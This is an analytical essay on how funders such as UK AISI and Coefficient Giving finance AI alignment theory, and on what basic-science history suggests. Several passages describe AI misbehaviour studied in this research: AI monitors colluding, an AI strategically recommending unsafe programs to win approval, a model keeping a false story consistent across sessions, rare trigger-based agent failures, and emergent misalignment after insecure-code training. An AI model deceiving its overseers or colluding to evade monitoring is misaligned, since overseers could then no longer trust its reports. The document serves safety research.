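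Many results of this kind rely on the learner being able to recover from its mistakes. Suppose a machine has two levers that look identical. One gives a reward of 1 a day for as long as the learner keeps using it, and the other destroys the machine. A learner that picks a lever with no other information has a 50% chance of losing everything, so its expected regret over T days is T/2. Pulling neither lever is worse, with a regret of T. In both cases, the average regret per day doesn't fall towards zero as T grows.

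UK AISI wants an algorithm that limits regret when there are traps, even if the real world is not among the possibilities the learner considered. It suggests password-guessing games as the standard test. In the lever example, no algorithm can succeed without outside help, such as advice from someone who knows the levers, so a useful theorem would have to state what help the learner needs. It would bear directly on the main worry about powerful AI, that a single action could do irreversible harm.

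### Agent foundations and decision theory

The trap problem comes from Vanessa Kosoy's research, and the call also draws on agent foundations elsewhere. The learning theory section ends with a part called "Inner Alignment and Agent Foundations", where UK AISI asks for "a computable, learning-aware decision theory" and for guarantees that still hold when an agent is part of its environment and can be changed by it. Older models such as AIXI rely on unlimited computation, perfectly observed rewards or a clear boundary between the agent and the world, and UK AISI points out that advanced systems will have none of these. The reading list includes the 2016 paper on logical induction.

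The American agencies' rules made it very hard for this kind of research to qualify, whereas UK AISI invited it by name. But UK AISI mostly treats MIRI's original question as a step towards understanding trained neural networks. One problem in its call is to use Kosoy's theory to look for two parts of a single network that have begun to treat each other as agents with private goals, and then to try to suppress this in a deliberately misaligned model. Another is to find learning guarantees for agents that can run on real hardware, rather than idealised ones.

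Decision theory also appears in the economics section, as open-source game theory, which studies agents that can read each other's code. Two people who play a prisoner's dilemma once have no safe way to cooperate, because each gains by betraying the other. Two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate safely if each cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, since neither can then gain by changing its code. The same ability could help AI systems collude, which could be dangerous when one monitors another. UK AISI asks how much AI systems should be able to see of each other's workings.

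### How UK AISI chose the projects

The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that 101 of them made the shortlist and 60 received funding. About 7% of applications succeeded, compared with 59% of those shortlisted, so most were rejected before the shortlist.

At that stage, applicants had only 500 words to explain the problem and their solution, 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. The planned gap between the deadline and the shortlist was only a week. Unless the reviewers started early, they would have had to read more than 160 applications per working day. At that pace, they could see whether a theorist had described a sensible problem, but not judge whether an unfamiliar approach would solve it.

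UK AISI assessed each application on five criteria:

- Relevance: the problem is clear and the work would advance the fund's research priorities.
- Feasibility: the plan is realistic for the time and money available.
- Innovation: the work goes beyond small improvements to existing research.
- Actionability: the outputs are clear and tangible, and there is a route by which other people will use them.
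- Capability: the team has the skills and record to do the work, at a reasonable cost.

Actionability is the hardest of the five criteria for theorists to meet. The guidance told applicants to explain how their findings would reach the people who needed them, and reviewers also considered the needs of industry and regulators. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says the organisers had no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and longer-term effects, and that they accepted a research paper as a deliverable. But an application had to pass all five criteria, so even a brilliant idea would fail if it had no route to use. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, a single recommender who loved such an idea could have funded it.

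The grant terms were also awkward for theory. UK AISI recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, or only 4 to 6 months if it funded them directly. It normally paid monthly in arrears, after researchers reported on agreed milestones. Unless researchers had a good reason for not finishing, the funders could end the grant or ask for some of the money back. A theorist can commit to trying an approach by a set date, but not to proving a theorem, so these terms favour smaller problems with more predictable results. The strength of this effect depends largely on how generously UK AISI interprets "a good reason".

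UK AISI gave shortlisted applicants unusual help with their theory of change, the steps by which research would lead to a safer outcome. Each applicant worked for about three or four weeks with a research sponsor, a UK AISI expert who also advised on the plan and budget. For example, if an economist had a promising idea about contracts but didn't know where an AI developer would use it, the sponsor could connect the idea to a gap in a safety case.

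Helping applicants improve their proposals was a good way to include people new to alignment, and few other funders in this field have tried anything like it. But the final reviewers learned less about each applicant's own understanding, because UK AISI had helped write the explanation. UK AISI partly addressed this by keeping sponsors off the final panel, so nobody assessed a proposal they had helped improve. Individual funders in the coalition could also score proposals by their own criteria.

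The fund built the field more by recruiting established researchers than by training new ones. It was less likely to approve applicants with no record of relevant work, and doctoral students could not lead a project unless their university employed them. Independent researchers could apply, but UK AISI would usually pair them with an organisation to manage the money. The Long-Term Future Fund, which paid many unproven people to find out whether they were good at theory, was much easier for newcomers to approach.

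### What the fund supported

By the time UK AISI announced the awards in February 2026, the fund had grown to £27 million. (Resolution's later figure of £30 million is probably rounded up.) If UK AISI spent it all on the 60 projects, the average award was £450,000, nearly three times ARIA's average for its first theorists.

UK AISI did not divide the awards between theory and experiment. A reasonable rule is to count a project as mainly theoretical if its main planned result is a theorem, a definition or a mathematical model, and it could succeed without training or testing an AI system. The table applies this rule to five projects. The descriptions of three come from UK AISI, and those of the other two come from *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, an announcement by Stanford's Department of Management Science and Engineering.

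| Project | Led by | Planned result | Mainly theoretical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism and information design | Dirk Bergemann (Yale) and Stephen Morris (MIT) | A framework for balancing safety and capability | Yes |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Benjamin Van Roy (Stanford) | A general model of how training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system | Yes |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | John Duchi (Stanford) | An account of the data needed to capture people's honest preferences | Probably |
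| Precision optimisation and symmetry breaking | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | Large-scale tests of a more predictable training method | No |
| Scientist AI | LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio | A working AI system | No |

Two of the five projects are clearly theoretical, and a third probably is. That share is not a good estimate for all 60, because UK AISI chose its three examples to show the range of projects, and Stanford was naming its own professors.

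Bergemann and Morris are economists who study how rules and information affect people's choices. Part of their field deals with persuasion. For example, suppose an AI system checks computer programs, 30% of which are safe, and its goal is to get people to approve as many as possible. People will approve a program if they think it is at least 50% likely to be safe. The system can recommend every safe program and just enough unsafe ones to make up another 30% of the total. Half of the recommended programs are then safe, so people approve all of them, or 60% of the total, even though they know exactly how the system chooses.

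If the overseers commit to approving programs only when the chance of safety is at least 90%, the system can add unsafe ones amounting to no more than 3.3% of all programs, since 30/(30 + 3.3) is about 90%. This improves the system's advice without changing its goals. It assumes that the overseers know how the system reports and can keep to their rule, and both may be difficult with a very capable AI.

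The project will study how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what developers give up as a result. It will also study "memory design". Developers can make an AI system forget, which an employer cannot do with an employee. For example, an overseer might ask the same system about a program in ten separate sessions, and it would be harder for the system to keep a false story consistent without memory of its earlier answers. This is a promising use of theory from outside the field because economists have studied incentives for decades, but mostly for people who remember their past interactions.

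Silverstein and Ganguli are working on the training process. Current training methods can produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed a method, Energy Conserving Descent, whose results are supposed to follow a known probability distribution. Silverstein and Ganguli will test it at a meaningful scale to see whether it can steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. Knowing the distribution will not be enough for this, because researchers must also work out which solutions are aligned, and that is much of the original problem.

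The LawZero project, by contrast, is trying to build a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Bengio also sits on the expert panel that advises the fund on its direction. Advising on direction differs from choosing grants, and UK AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest when assessing applications, but it would still be helpful to know how it handled this one.

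None of these five projects is agent foundations research in MIRI's sense, although Van Roy's comes close in subject. The call shows that UK AISI was willing to consider such work, but not that it funded much of it.

### The partners and the missing second round

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £12 million that the fund added after its launch. OpenAI said alignment needs research that will matter even if today's methods do not scale to more capable systems. When UK AISI announced the awards, it similarly warned that these methods might not scale. OpenAI's reasoning resembles Victoria Krakovna's case for a portfolio, since the company works mainly with current methods and has reason to pay others to prepare in case those methods fail. This is a good argument for funding theory, but it applies equally to any experiment that does not depend on current methods.

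OpenAI also said its money would not affect which projects the fund chose and would only let it support more approved teams, according to the Particle.news summary *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project as First 60 Grants Are Awarded*. At the average award, £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects. The contribution is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's confidence in the fund's selection than of enthusiasm for theory in particular.

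Canada's AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, backed the fund from the start. Australia's AI Safety Institute joined at the same time as OpenAI. UK AISI lists them as partners without saying how much they gave.

When UK AISI announced the awards, it said that applications for a second round would open in the summer of 2026. By mid-August, its web page *The Alignment Project* said instead that UK AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. The page gives no reason. Irving and others who ran the fund have left to start Resolution, which may have made another round harder to organise.

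The delay before another funding round matters more for theory than for a single experiment with a clear end. UK AISI persuaded economists, physicists and mathematicians to spend up to two years on problems that were new to many of them. The shortest projects could end before another round opens, and researchers who have just learned enough to ask better questions may have to return to their old subjects to find funding.

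## Coefficient Giving's 2025 call and its grant to Resolution

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving granted $160 million to Resolution, which Geoffrey Irving and his colleagues had left UK AISI to found. The grant was about 11 times the total that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave MIRI between 2016 and 2020. By early 2025, the funder was looking for theory about trained neural networks, and some of Resolution's founders were already working on such theory. It had once doubted MIRI, and it still did not share MIRI's view of what theory should be about.

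### What the 2025 call asked for

In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas, and more if enough applications were good. It expected most grants to be between $50,000 and $5 million. It marked eight areas as favourites, said it would set a high bar for three, and warned that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew.

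Most of the areas called for experiments on language models, such as searching for inputs that make them misbehave. Two were mainly theoretical. One, a favourite, was estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals, and the other was studying the inductive biases of training. Open Philanthropy's case for them was a cautious form of the guarantee argument, since it wanted a theory that showed how far people could trust a system, which is less than a proof of safety. It expected many safety techniques to fail once AI systems could outsmart their overseers, and thought the techniques that lasted would probably need "a more principled theory of the behavior of our AI systems".

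Agent foundations fell within one of the high-bar areas. In its guide to the 21 areas, Open Philanthropy (2025) said it might support research into what agents are and which kinds of superintelligent mind would keep their goals stable. But it thought the topic had long had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and it preferred proposals with some connection to experiments. It also said it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. Entirely new plans for aligning superintelligence faced the same high bar, but for these Open Philanthropy offered planning grants of three or six months, which let it explore a speculative idea cheaply before deciding whether to fund a full project.

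### Estimating rare misbehaviour

The preferred of the two theoretical areas came largely from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the theory nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded some years after advising Open Philanthropy on its review of MIRI. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* reproduces Open Philanthropy's description of its November 2022 grant of $1.25 million to ARC. The grant followed one that March and provided two years of general support for work on techniques that would suit existing machine learning and still work in future systems. Some of the money may have paid for testing models, since METR began as part of ARC.

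Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton had precisely defined the problem as estimating the chance that a model will produce an output too rare to turn up in random tests, given the model and an exact description of the inputs it will receive.

Suppose an AI agent that handles payments sends money to a stranger only if three odd features appear in the same message. Each feature appears independently in one message in 1,000, so the agent fails once in a billion messages, and a million random tests would almost certainly miss the failure. One remedy is importance sampling, in which testers write messages where each feature appears half the time, so the agent fails in an eighth of them. The testers then correct for making each feature 500 times as common. If they see 100 failures in 800 tests, their estimate is 100/800 × 1/500³, which is one in a billion.

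This works only if the testers can find the features, and the conditions for a real failure may be too complicated for that. Open Philanthropy was therefore more excited about activation extrapolation, in which researchers record a model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and estimate how often rarer combinations would occur. Suppose the agent fails whenever two internal signals are strong at once, and each is strong in one message in 10,000. In 100,000 tests, the researchers would see each signal strong about ten times and probably never see both strong together. If the signals are independent, the chance of failure is one in 100 million.

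But training may have linked the signals. If one is strong in 5% of the messages where the other is strong, the agent fails once in 200,000 messages, which is 500 times the estimated rate. There would still be a 61% chance that the 100,000 tests showed no failures, so the researchers would have to find the link by understanding the network.

ARC's wider programme aims to formalise how to reason in this situation using "heuristic arguments", estimates that treat quantities as independent until someone finds a reason why they are not. A complete proof about a large network is probably out of reach, but a heuristic argument might be short enough to find, and researchers could improve it whenever they discovered another dependence. The estimate could still be badly wrong if they missed one.

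Unlike much alignment theory, this work gives a funder early signs of whether it is succeeding. Open Philanthropy preferred test cases in which researchers could check their estimate against the true rate, found by brute force. A method that works for one-in-a-million failures may not work for one-in-a-trillion failures, but researchers can at least discard one that doesn't work for the more common failures.

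Open Philanthropy was stricter with theorists who wanted to study inductive biases, meaning which solutions training favours. It believed that experiments were usually a better way to answer questions about today's language models. It wanted theory for questions that experiments cannot settle, such as those about every possible input, or about systems whose answers people have reason to distrust. Applicants had to avoid assumptions that would fail in realistic conditions, and they had to check that real networks did not commonly violate their claims. Ideally, they would test the theory in small models first and in language models as soon as possible.

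The call also set a mathematical requirement for explanations of why neural networks do well on new data. By the "no free lunch" theorem, no learning method beats another when averaged over every pattern the data could follow. An explanation therefore has to state what is special about real data, and a theorem about networks alone is not enough. These requirements are looser than DARPA's 5% rule, but they would exclude most work on idealised agents for the same reason.

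Open Philanthropy acknowledged in a footnote that fundamental research often takes years or decades to become useful. It thought the research might still be ready in time if AI progress was slow or if society chose to slow it down. If progress was fast, it thought AI assistants might automate the research, and that work done now would make early assistants more reliable and give them something to build on. A year later, Resolution based its whole case on this last possibility.

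### Resolution's portfolio

Resolution launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Two weeks later, Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that a friend and former colleague had just started a formal verification company with the same name. The founders came from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, the learning-theory group that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had also supported, and included Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. Resolution aimed to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, it had merged with Timaeus and had nearly 30 staff after its first couple of months.

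Resolution's founders do not know of any approach that is highly likely to succeed, so they plan to pursue several at once.

| Area | Main question |
|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | How can people or AI systems supervise a more capable system? |
| Learning theory | Which solutions does training favour, and when does it settle on them? |
| Heuristic arguments | What does a model know, and how likely is it to do something rare? |
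| Game theory and agent foundations | How do strategic systems behave, including ones that can read each other's code? |
| Personas | Why do a model's traits go together, and does this survive further training? |

Murfet specialises in singular learning theory. Ordinary statistics often assumes that a single setting of a model's parameters fits the data best. In a neural network, many settings fit equally well, and singular learning theory uses the geometry of those settings to work out which solutions learning favours. In a toy example, a model has two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1. One solution fits the data almost perfectly whenever a × b is within 0.01 of zero, which holds for about 5.6% of all settings. Another fits equally well whenever a is within 0.01 of zero, which holds for only 1%. If more data tighten the tolerance to 0.0001, the shares fall to about 0.10% and 0.01%,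 and the first goes from under six times the second to about ten times.

If "answer honestly" and "answer what the grader will believe" are two such solutions, this geometry might help predict which one a model will learn. Nobody can yet identify either rule among the parameters of a large model, so this application is a long way from the toy example. Even so, Open Philanthropy had suggested in its 2025 guide studying how deep learning departs from singular learning theory's idealised limits, and had cited work by Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, who became one of Resolution's founders.

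The study of personas starts from experiments. In one that Irving described to 80,000 Hours, researchers trained a model to write insecure code without pointing out the flaws, and the model also began to admire dictators. Models seem to learn from human writing which traits go together, so changing one trait changes others. This could help alignment if good traits also go together. But heavy training can disrupt these links, and there is almost no theory to predict when.

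Resolution wants these groups in one organisation because it expects each to fill gaps in the others' work. Learning theorists might find the moments in training when intervention has the most effect, while oversight researchers work out what behaviour to encourage at those moments. Resolution also expects some ideas from agent foundations to be useful with existing language models, well before anyone reaches that branch's more ambitious goals. This is closer to what Open Philanthropy asked for in 2025 than to the programme it reviewed in 2016.

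A portfolio of approaches gives less protection against total failure when they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose there are six independent approaches, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Now suppose that all six need automation, which has a 20% chance of working, and that each has a 25% chance of success if it does. Each approach still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 0.2 × (1 − 0.75⁶), or about 16%. Resolution's approaches use different mathematics, but all depend heavily on automation to be ready in time.

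### The automation argument step by step

Resolution's case for automating theory runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence may arrive within a few years. Irving's single most likely estimate is two to three, although he accepts that it could take ten. At an academic pace, alignment theory would probably come too late.
2. AI systems can now run many experiments by themselves and do some original mathematics.
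3. They are better at tasks with checkable results, because developers can reward correct answers during training. A computer can check a formal proof.
4. Theory may therefore speed up more than experimental alignment research, where a good score on today's models may reveal little about superintelligent ones.
5. Researchers who use both theory and experiments have two ways to catch false progress, so each person can safely direct more automated work.

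In this plan, people choose which problems to work on and how to describe them mathematically. The AI systems then propose conjectures, try to prove them, look for counterexamples and run numerical experiments. Resolution expects much of the early work to be mundane, such as getting a model to check its results against another developer's model. People and machines would build a large body of work together, as programmers already do with coding agents.

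Adding a theoretical check to an experiment can help much more if the two make independent mistakes. Suppose automated researchers produce 1,000 claims, of which 50 are true. An experiment accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, leaving 45 true and 95 false, so only 32% of the accepted claims are true. If a theoretical check is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the experiment's, about 40 true claims and 10 false ones remain, and 81% are true. But suppose both checks rely on the same mistaken idea of what makes a system safe, so that the theoretical check accepts 70% of the false claims that survived the experiment. Then only 38% of the remaining claims are true, slightly more than after the experiment alone.

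Irving also argues that experiments are a worse guide in alignment than in the rest of AI research. When AlphaGo's developers trained it against itself, it sometimes seemed superhuman and then lost badly to a person, so they fixed the problem and tried again. This approach works for making AI more capable because a failure produces a weak model, which developers eventually notice. If a superintelligent system had the wrong goals, they might not get a second attempt. In Irving's illustration, both kinds of failure happen 20% of the time, but developers can learn only from the weak model.

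This is a good reason to want theory, but it does not show that theory is easier to automate. That claim depends on the third step, and a computer can check only whether a theorem follows from its assumptions. Judging whether the theorem is relevant to a real AI system is as hard as judging what an experiment means. The argument for a larger speed-up is therefore strong for proving theorems but much weaker for alignment theory as a whole.

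### What AI mathematics shows so far

Resolution's main evidence from mathematics is a 2026 result on Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than n, and AI models disproved this. The result is strong evidence that AI can do original mathematics, since people had worked on the problem for decades. But Erdős had already posed an exact question. Resolution points out that the AI ran on its own over a large set of well-defined problems, unlike the work Resolution expects to do at first.

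In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many came with computer-checked proofs in Lean. The amount is stronger evidence for Resolution's claim that machines can now do a lot of proving. But OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

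That warning matters for Resolution because it plans to use AI mainly for informal mathematics. Its founders write that a proof is worth a thousand experiments and that "even a pseudo-proof is worth hundreds". The second claim is doubtful when AI can write hundreds of plausible arguments in a day and an expert has to check each one for mistakes. Resolution could ask for Lean proofs instead, but somebody would first have to define every term exactly, and the lack of good definitions is one of the field's main problems.

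### Who chooses the definitions

Resolution's founders suspect that definitions are the hardest part of mathematics. If they are right, definitions will increasingly limit theorists' progress as machines get faster at proving theorems. Suppose a theorist spends 80% of their time on proofs and tests and 20% on definitions. If AI makes the proofs and tests 20 times as fast but doesn't speed up the definitions, a project takes 0.8/20 + 0.2 = 24% as long as before. Even if proofs and tests were instant, a 20-year programme would still take four years, or ten if definitions took up half of the theorist's time.

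A correct theorem can also describe the wrong thing. The early theory of debate assumed that both sides argue optimally, so checking its proof by computer would not have revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments. Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, found it by having people argue about physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. She had already fixed several other faults in the debate rules but got stuck on this one.

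Irving answers the worry about definitions in two ways. He argues that so few people have worked on alignment theory that some good definitions may be fairly shallow. For example, nobody has a good mathematical model of a system that reasons quickly with a large stock of rules of thumb it cannot explain. He thinks a strong theorist might make progress on this in six months or a year. He also thinks automation will help indirectly, because a theorist who can see within hours what follows from a definition can try many more definitions.

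The founders of the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new theory nonprofit, have a similar view from their experience in cryptography. They expect definitions and constructions to develop together, because a new protocol may reveal the right concept and an impossibility result may show that researchers have posed the problem badly. If alignment theory works the same way, the calculation above is too pessimistic, because faster proofs would also reduce the time theorists spend on definitions.

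Irving's answers make the objection less serious, but he offers them as hopes and does not think success is likely. His answers also help most when a bad definition quickly leads to a strange theorem. In debate, the theorem looked fine, and people found the fault by arguing with each other. Resolution's plan to combine theory with experiments is a sensible response to that kind of error if the experiments can imitate the relevant weaknesses of a superintelligent system.

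### Why the grant was so large

Coefficient Giving appears to have said little in public about why it made the grant. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the award "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The best evidence of what persuaded the funder is therefore indirect and comes from the 2025 call and Resolution's descriptions of itself.

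The grantmaker also had much more money to spend than in 2016. Its main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, gave away more than $600 million in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. They want to give away most of their fortune as quickly as they can, but it keeps growing. When donors have trouble spending fast enough, a large speculative grant takes less money away from other grants.

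Even so, the award was far larger than the funder's other grants for similar work. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving granted $36 million to Redwood Research, a group that investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. In December 2025, the funder awarded $412,500 over two years for academic work on safer AI agents, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). The grant to Resolution was almost 390 times that amount.

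Coefficient Giving's own history also gives it a reason to tolerate speculation. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) says that its early AI funding "felt highly speculative at the time" and that many of its most important grantees had not looked impressive at first. One was the training programme MATS, which received $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student-run side project. But the funder picked these examples after they had succeeded. They also support making many small grants to unproven people, whereas Resolution got one very large grant because its founders already had strong reputations.

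### Objections to the grant

Coefficient Giving decided quickly. Resolution says six weeks passed between their first conversation and confirmation of the grant. In 2025, Coefficient Giving had told applicants for grants of up to $5 million to expect a decision in about two months. Six weeks is enough to assess the founders, whose earlier work was public, but hardly enough to test whether automated theory is likely to succeed. However, if superintelligence is two or three years away, a six-month review would use up much of the time left for the research.

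A grant this large can also move existing researchers between organisations without adding many new ones to the field. Resolution's founders acknowledge that the field is short of experienced people who could start new organisations, and that hiring them may make the shortage worse. They also do not plan to train early-career people, and admit that this may reduce opportunities for them. In 2017, Daniel Dewey expected most of the benefit of technical safety grants to come from bringing more people into the field, whereas the case for Resolution depends much more on the research itself.

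Resolution replies that part of its unconditional money is for grants to researchers elsewhere, although it describes this budget as small. It intends to publish openly and quickly unless a result could help someone do harm, and to share its tools with similar organisations where security allows. It also argues that a large group can afford the security that AI companies may require before giving outsiders access to their best models. That may well be true, but it also means that Resolution's plan to automate its research depends on those companies' cooperation.

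Resolution's founders considered joining an AI company and decided against it. They think safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, almost all of them experimental, and that outsiders are freer to raise the alarm if alignment proves very hard. This is a version of the neglect argument, now applied more to the companies than to other philanthropists. Irving says the companies do hardly any theory because experiments have worked so well for them. He accepts that they might be right to keep relying on experiments, but wants the world to pursue both theory and experiments.

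The structure of the grant gives Coefficient Giving limited protection if the research fails. Only the last $52 million is conditional, and it depends on hiring and computing needs, not on research results. A group could meet both conditions and still prove nothing useful. ARIA, by contrast, cancelled its £18 million machine-learning award when new evidence undermined the case for it.

Before the grant, Resolution had hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, then at least ten times as much if its early work succeeded. The $160 million is therefore better understood as a very expensive pilot for a programme that could cost more than $1 billion, and the later decision about whether to continue is more important. On the option-value argument, the pilot is worthwhile only if a funder can make that decision from its results.

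Resolution counts obstacles as successes, which makes its work harder to evaluate. Irving wants the organisation to celebrate a proof that some approach to alignment cannot work, as complexity theorists celebrate their results on why certain methods cannot settle whether P equals NP. Such a proof would be valuable, and it might even help persuade governments to slow AI development. But if both progress and obstacles count in Resolution's favour, a funder has to decide in advance what would count against it. One reasonable test is whether AI developers change how they train or supervise their models because of a result Resolution has proved, positive or negative.

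The money for a second stage may come partly from the success of companies whose work Resolution considers dangerous. Resolution hopes that the OpenAI Foundation and donors enriched by Anthropic's IPO will greatly increase funding for AI safety. Tuna and Moskovitz also had a stake in Anthropic, worth an estimated $500 million in late 2025, which they had moved into a nonprofit vehicle to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Resolution chose to stay outside the AI companies so that it could speak freely about obstacles to alignment, but it may find that harder if its next funders owe their wealth to those companies.

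## What basic-science funding shows about paying for speculative theory

Resolution's founders defend alignment theory with a forecast about AI. Other advocates cite past work by Michael Faraday, Alan Turing and Claude Shannon. Faraday generated an electric current from magnetism in 1831, half a century before the first public power stations. Turing described a general-purpose computer in 1936 while answering a question about the foundations of mathematics. Shannon worked out in 1948 how much information a noisy channel can carry. A funder who demanded early proof of usefulness might have rejected all three.

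### Why basic research needs outside money

Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, gave the classic defence of undirected research in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939). He gave most of the credit for radio to James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz, who had discovered the underlying physics with no use in mind, rather than to Guglielmo Marconi, whom the public credited with inventing it. Flexner wanted institutions to hire gifted people and leave them alone, and he accepted that this would waste some money and support a few cranks. His institute employed Kurt Gödel, whose theorems MIRI's researchers later had to work around.

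Vannevar Bush, who ran American scientific research during the Second World War, used this to argue for public funding in *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945). He described basic research as capital that industry and medicine draw on, and asked for a federal agency to replenish it. Congress created the NSF five years later.

In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), Richard Nelson explained why companies underinvest in basic research. A company pays the full cost of its research but often cannot use or sell most of what it discovers. If a piece of research costs 10 and is worth 4 to the company that pays for it and 1 to each of 20 others, it is worth 24 in total, but no company would fund it alone. Kenneth Arrow added in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that knowledge is hard to sell, because buyers cannot tell what an idea is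 worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay. Companies also avoid research that will probably fail, because they cannot insure against failure, whereas a government can spread the risk over many projects.

This reasoning applies well to AI safety. If a company found a way to prevent an AI catastrophe, most of the benefit would go to people who had paid nothing for it. That strengthens the neglect argument, because it gives others a reason not to fund the work, whatever its quality. But the reasoning covers any research whose benefits spread widely, so it supports philanthropic funding for experiments that everyone can learn from as much as for theory.

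Nelson also counted unexpected uses as a benefit, but some unexpected uses of alignment theory could do harm. For example, a company might use a better theory of learning to build more capable systems sooner.

### Famous successes and forgotten failures

Flexner chose his examples knowing how they had turned out. People asking for grants don't mention Lord Kelvin's 1867 theory that atoms were knotted whirlpools in the ether, an invisible fluid that physicists believed filled space. Able physicists worked on the theory for about two decades, and its main legacy was a set of tables of knots that helped start a new branch of mathematics.

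Turing's discovery came out of a failed programme. The mathematician David Hilbert wanted a proof that mathematics is free of contradictions, and a mechanical procedure for deciding whether any given statement is provable. Gödel showed in 1931 that no such proof was possible, and in 1936 Turing and Alonzo Church independently ruled out the procedure. A funder of basic science would count this as a great success, because computer science grew out of it. But it should worry a funder who wants guarantees from alignment theory, because Hilbert got neither the proof nor the procedure, and even a very valuable by-product would not make an AI system safe.

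Shannon's work is a better precedent. He proved that codes can make transmission almost error-free at any rate below a channel's limit, but he did not show how to build practical ones. Engineers first came close to the limit with practical codes in 1993, 45 years later. The limit was useful long before that because engineers could use it to see how much room for improvement remained. UK AISI hopes that proven bounds on what AI systems can hide will be useful in the same way.

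None of the three had to convince a review panel that a project would succeed. Faraday had a post at the Royal Institution in London, Turing had a college fellowship at Cambridge, and Shannon worked at Bell Labs, whose parent company ran most of America's telephones and so had a strong interest in noisy channels. Their careers support giving able people time, but they do not help a funder choose a research agenda.

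A fairer test is to measure how much of all published research was later used. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones did this in *The Dual Frontier* (2017) by tracing citations between 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles. About 80% of the papers that had received any citations were connected to a later patent, typically through a chain of two to four citations. Mathematics was among the fields with the longest chains.

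This suggests that people can easily overlook the practical value of mathematics. Daniel Dewey searched for cases in which an axiomatic theory had directly helped with a real AI system, and such a search would miss a theory that helped from three steps away. However, a chain of citations linking an invention to a paper does not show that the invention depended on that paper. If every paper cites 30 others, one paper leads back to as many as 27,000 in three steps, so some of these connections must mean very little.

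### Long grants to people

The best-known evidence for funding people rather than projects comes from *Incentives and Creativity*, a 2011 study by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso that compared two ways of paying for biomedical research in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appoints scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and tends to be forgiving at the first renewal. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly gives shorter grants for specified projects.

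Azoulay and his co-authors compared 73 HHMI investigators with about 400 other scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, giving more weight to those who most resembled the HHMI group. After their appointment, the HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison predicted, and 96% more papers among the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. We would expect more hits and more flops if the scientists were taking greater risks.

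HHMI chose its investigators, so it may have picked people who were about to do well anyway. In their evidence review *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2025, revised January 2026), Franzoni and Veugelers add that HHMI's longer grants could explain the result, as could its practice of not asking for preliminary findings. They also cite research showing that academics depart further from their earlier work after getting tenure. This supports Evan Hubinger's wish to give proven alignment researchers "a sort of tenure".

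The precedent is weaker for choosing whom to fund, because HHMI's scientists had long records of experiments that other laboratories could repeat, and few independent alignment theorists have such records. The flops also did HHMI little harm, because it was supporting many scientists working on different subjects.

### How well reviewers predict results

Clancy's *What does peer review know?* surveys the evidence on peer review, beginning with a 2015 study by Danielle Li and Leila Agha of 137,215 grants that the NIH made between 1980 and 2008. Expert committees at the NIH rank each application against the others they see that year, and Li and Agha asked whether better-ranked grants had better results. They compared grants from the same committee and year, and adjusted for each applicant's institution, earlier publications and earlier grants.

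Among otherwise similar grants, a ranking about ten percentile points lower was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers, and about 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1% of their year. Reviewers therefore saw something in the proposals that was not on the applicants' CVs, and they were not simply picking safe projects.

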